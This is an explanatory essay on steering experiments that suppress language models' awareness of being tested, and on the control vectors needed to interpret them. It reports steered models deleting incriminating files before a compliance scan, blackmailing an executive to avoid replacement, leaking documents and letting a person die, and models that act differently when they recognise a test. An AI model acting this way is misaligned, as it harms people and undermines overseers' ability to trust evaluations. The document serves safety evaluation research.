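In the most striking example, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. The unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. After Anthropic used a contrastive vector to steer it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic also offers less interesting explanations. The steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or put it into a state in which it took every available action without considering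 the ethics.

Results varied by test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved, while steering produced one or a few bad actions. On a test about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and steering never made it misbehave. An earlier training snapshot was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. In 50 longer audits, the effects of the strongest vectors clearly exceeded the range for random features, mainly because these vectors made the model go along with harmful instructions.

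Anthropic then checked whether the chosen features matter without steering. In 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot, the activity of the four features that had grown during training weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, even among those that didn't mention a test. This is better evidence than steering that the features play some part in ordinary behaviour, though evidently a small one, because steering can show only that a direction can change behaviour.

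Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors represented ethics as well as test awareness, in which case subtracting them would weaken the model's ethics directly. It considered this unlikely because neither the contrastive prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad conduct.

### Later Claude models

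For its next large model, Anthropic removed training material that resembled honeypot tests. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a similar steering experiment, with a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length at the middle layer. This time the random features had effects.

| Test | Chosen vectors | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | Modestly more misbehaviour | Similar but weaker effect |
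| Blackmail | Slightly more with some vectors | No increase |
| Deception and sycophancy | Worse with several, better with some | Sometimes as large a change |

Anthropic attributes part of the audit result to steering itself, which pushes the model into unusual states. Anthropic judges that awareness affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, but notes that the vectors and tests differed. The deception and sycophancy tests add little to that judgement. If random directions move a score as far as the chosen ones, the experiment can't detect an awareness effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that awareness has no effect.

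Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the method again. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one steering intervention raised misbehaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. These results compare a steered model with unsteered ones, and the older models might also behave worse if steered. The comparison is therefore a demanding test of the claim that Opus 4.6 is safer than Sonnet 4.5, but it can't show that Opus 4.6 is less safe than Opus 4.5.

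How often a model says it is being tested is also becoming a poorer measure of whether the steering has worked. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. A vector that only stopped the model from mentioning the test would look successful on this measure, even though the model still suspected a test. In a UK AISI investigation, Kimi K2.5 blackmailed at similar rates whether or not it mentioned a test, so what a model says about tests may be a poor guide to how it will behave.

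Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. According to notes on the results in *Evaluation Awareness*, steering made the model more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Greater compliance with harmful instructions was also the main change in Sonnet 4.5's audits. This change would be expected if steering stopped a model from suspecting a test, but also if it made the model less careful in general, so interpreting the result depends heavily on the control.

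### A vector about bookshelves

A natural placebo for a contrastive vector is another one built the same way from sentences unrelated to tests. The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team tried this in 2026 on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary.

The team used Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds compromising information about him. They steered all layers at once with vectors that contrast evaluation with deployment, including one based on earlier work by Hua and colleagues. They also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not severely impaired its abilities.

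One control vector came from contrasting "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with the same sentence about the top shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the Hua vector did. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when the team steered it towards "bottom shelf". When steered towards "top shelf", it often said it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. Smith gives no exact rates, so it is hard to tell how closely the two vectors' effects matched.

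With the book vector as a baseline, the change in GLM-5's behaviour under the Hua vector does not show that the words about evaluation were responsible. If the unsteered model had been the only baseline, the same change would have seemed to expose behaviour that GLM-5 hides during tests.

### Why an unrelated vector is not neutral

For a small push, the change in the model's tendency to blackmail is roughly

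change in log-odds ≈ α⟨g, v⟩

where g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to raise the odds of blackmail fastest. A vector is neutral only if it is perpendicular to g. The topic of the sentences doesn't guarantee this. Subtracting one set of activations from another keeps every difference between them, including associations that the researcher never thought of. "Top" and "bottom", for instance, also suggest rank and quality.

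The formula also predicts that reversing the vector will reverse its effect, as happened with the book vector. General damage to the model would be more likely to change behaviour in the same way whichever sign is used, so testing both signs helps to separate the vector's effect from general damage. If f(α) is the blackmail rate at strength α, then [f(α) − f(−α)]/2 measures the effect of the direction, and [f(α) + f(−α)]/2 − f(0) measures the change common to both signs.

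This works best for weak steering. Smith reports that some effects on GLM-5 changed direction as the strength increased. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model away from altruism made it slightly more selfish up to a strength of 2, but above that it offered other players more money. A control that looks neutral at one strength may have a large effect at another.

Other experiments show that a vector's label doesn't determine its effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five supposedly different traits and found that all five mainly changed how independently the model acted. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues) found that steering vectors consistently changed the success rate of jailbreaks. If many vectors affect the same few broad tendencies, a vector about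 bookshelves could easily affect one too.

A model may also react to the steering itself. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* cites evidence that models can detect changes to their activations regardless of content, including random vectors and noise. Steering meant to hide a test might therefore give the model a new reason to suspect one.

A control with an equal effect doesn't prove that the intended vector works by accident. The book vector changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test as well as how often it blackmailed, so it may have worked by changing the model's awareness. If so, it was a second active treatment rather than a placebo. According to Smith, the team still believe that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between tested and untested behaviour. They had found separate signs that GLM-5 behaves differently on honeypot tests because it recognises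 them. Their result mainly weakens the evidence from steering, and they recommend caution about safety claims based on that evidence.

A single unrelated pair is not enough for a baseline. With many pairs, an evaluator can measure how far an arbitrary contrastive vector moves the blackmail rate and check whether the intended one moves it further. If one intended vector is no different from 19 unrelated ones, it will still have the largest effect 5% of the time. An evaluator who tries 14 intended vectors and reports the best needs many more controls. With ten controls, one of the 14 intended vectors would have the largest effect 58% of the time by chance, and lowering that to 5% takes 266 controls.

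Steering vectors of equal length can still damage the model by different amounts. A contributor to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* expects future experiments to use controls that lower the model's performance by the same amount as the intended vector. Matching the damage matters because a model made worse at planning may also be worse at misbehaving, which would hide an effect of removing its awareness of being tested.

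### Noise as a control

Another kind of control draws every entry of the vector from a Gaussian distribution, so the vector represents no topic. An experiment on Qwen3.6-27B compared this control with a meaningful vector. The researchers made that vector by contrasting prompts that said a script would check the answer with prompts that said a person would evaluate it. Steering the model towards the script prompts made it more violent and power-seeking on several tests.

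A reader suggested comparing this vector with one about top and bottom shelves. Another reader repeated part of the experiment with a Gaussian vector of the same length. On a 100-point scale, power-seeking in the model's answers scored 19 without steering, 24 with the Gaussian vector and 33 with a recreated grader vector. The recreated vector's score was therefore 14 points above the unsteered baseline and 9 above the Gaussian baseline.

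The reader also split the vector in two, because the original prompts varied both who would grade the answer and whether the grader would reward correctness or general quality. The table includes two scenarios from the same family as the blackmail test: one where the model can cause a person's death, and one where it can leak confidential documents. In each pair of figures, the first is the rate when steering away from the automated grader and the second is the rate when steering towards it. For noise, the two directions are arbitrary.

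| | Causes a death | Leaks documents | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Not given | Not given | 19 |
| Full grader vector | 14%, 84% | 34%, 92% | 33 |
| Who grades | 32%, 74% | 82%, 90% | 42 |
| What the grader rewards | 22%, 92% | 38%, 92% | 13 |
| Gaussian noise | 54%, 36% | 94%, 48% | 24 |

In the scenario about a death, reversing the grader vector changed the rate by 70 points, while reversing the noise changed it by only 18. This is fair evidence that the grader vector does more than disturb the model. For leaking, reversing the grader vector changed the rate by 58 points, and reversing the noise changed it by 46. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs each, and with that many runs a 46-point difference is very unlikely to be luck. Because the noise also had a strong effect on leaking, a researcher who had measured only leaking would have had little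 reason to attribute the grader vector's effect to its content.

The reader used one noise vector, which has the same weakness as a single random set of attention heads. The two halves of the grader vector also had opposite effects on power-seeking, so the full vector's score of 33 doesn't measure the effect of either.

This experiment is also relevant to Anthropic's argument that its vectors probably don't contain ethics because the prompts don't mention it. The grader vector had a cosine similarity of 0.018 with a vector that contrasts ruthless and ethical behaviour, about as close to perpendicular as a random direction. Steering with the grader vector still changed whether the model would let somebody die. Harmless prompt wording and low similarity to one "ethics" vector therefore don't rule out a direct effect on behaviour.

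Each control removes a different explanation:

| Control | What it shares with a contrastive vector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Length | Directions that the model normally uses may have larger effects |
| Random SAE feature | Length, if rescaled, and a direction learned from real activations | Contrastive vectors may mix many features |
| Unrelated sentence pair | Method of construction, and length if rescaled | The control may change test awareness too |

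### A model whose untested behaviour is known

None of these controls shows whether a steered model behaves as it would in real use, because nobody knows how it would behave there. Researchers can get around this by training a model to behave differently in tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) does this with a harmless habit, the use of type hints, notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds.

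Hua and colleagues further trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents saying that it used type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. The documents also taught it to recognise signs of an evaluation, such as the name of a fictional evaluator, "Wood Labs". More training then reinforced the habit. They built a steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts, using the model as it was before any of this training. This matters because evaluators of a real model don't know which behaviour it hides, so they can't design the vector around it. Steering made the trained model act as if it were deployed, even during evaluation.

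The model's behaviour in deployment is known, so the experiment has a target. Steering should bring the model's behaviour under test to the same level, and going past that level is also a failure. In most steering experiments, the evaluator sees only that misbehaviour rose and can't tell whether it rose too little or too much.

A factorial design makes further use of such a model, with the sign of a test present or absent and the steering on or off. These figures for the use of type hints are invented:

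| | Sign of a test | No sign of a test |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90% | 10% |
| Vector that hides the test | 10% | 10% |
| Vector that discourages type hints directly | 10% | 0% |

Both vectors have the same effect in the left-hand column, which is all an ordinary steering experiment measures. They differ only in the right-hand column, where there is no test, because a vector that works by hiding the test should change little there. Running the book vector through this design would show whether it reduces the model's awareness of being tested or changes its behaviour in some other way.

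Steering that works on type hints may not work on blackmail. Type hints have no moral content, so a vector that also weakened the model's ethics could go unnoticed. Hua and colleagues also planted the link between tests and behaviour. A link that develops by itself may be harder to find, involve several directions, or differ between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that suppressing test awareness made some models safer and others less safe. A check closer to the blackmail case would be to plant a harmful behaviour that appears only outside tests, then steer the model with awareness vectors and, for comparison, with many unrelated ones.
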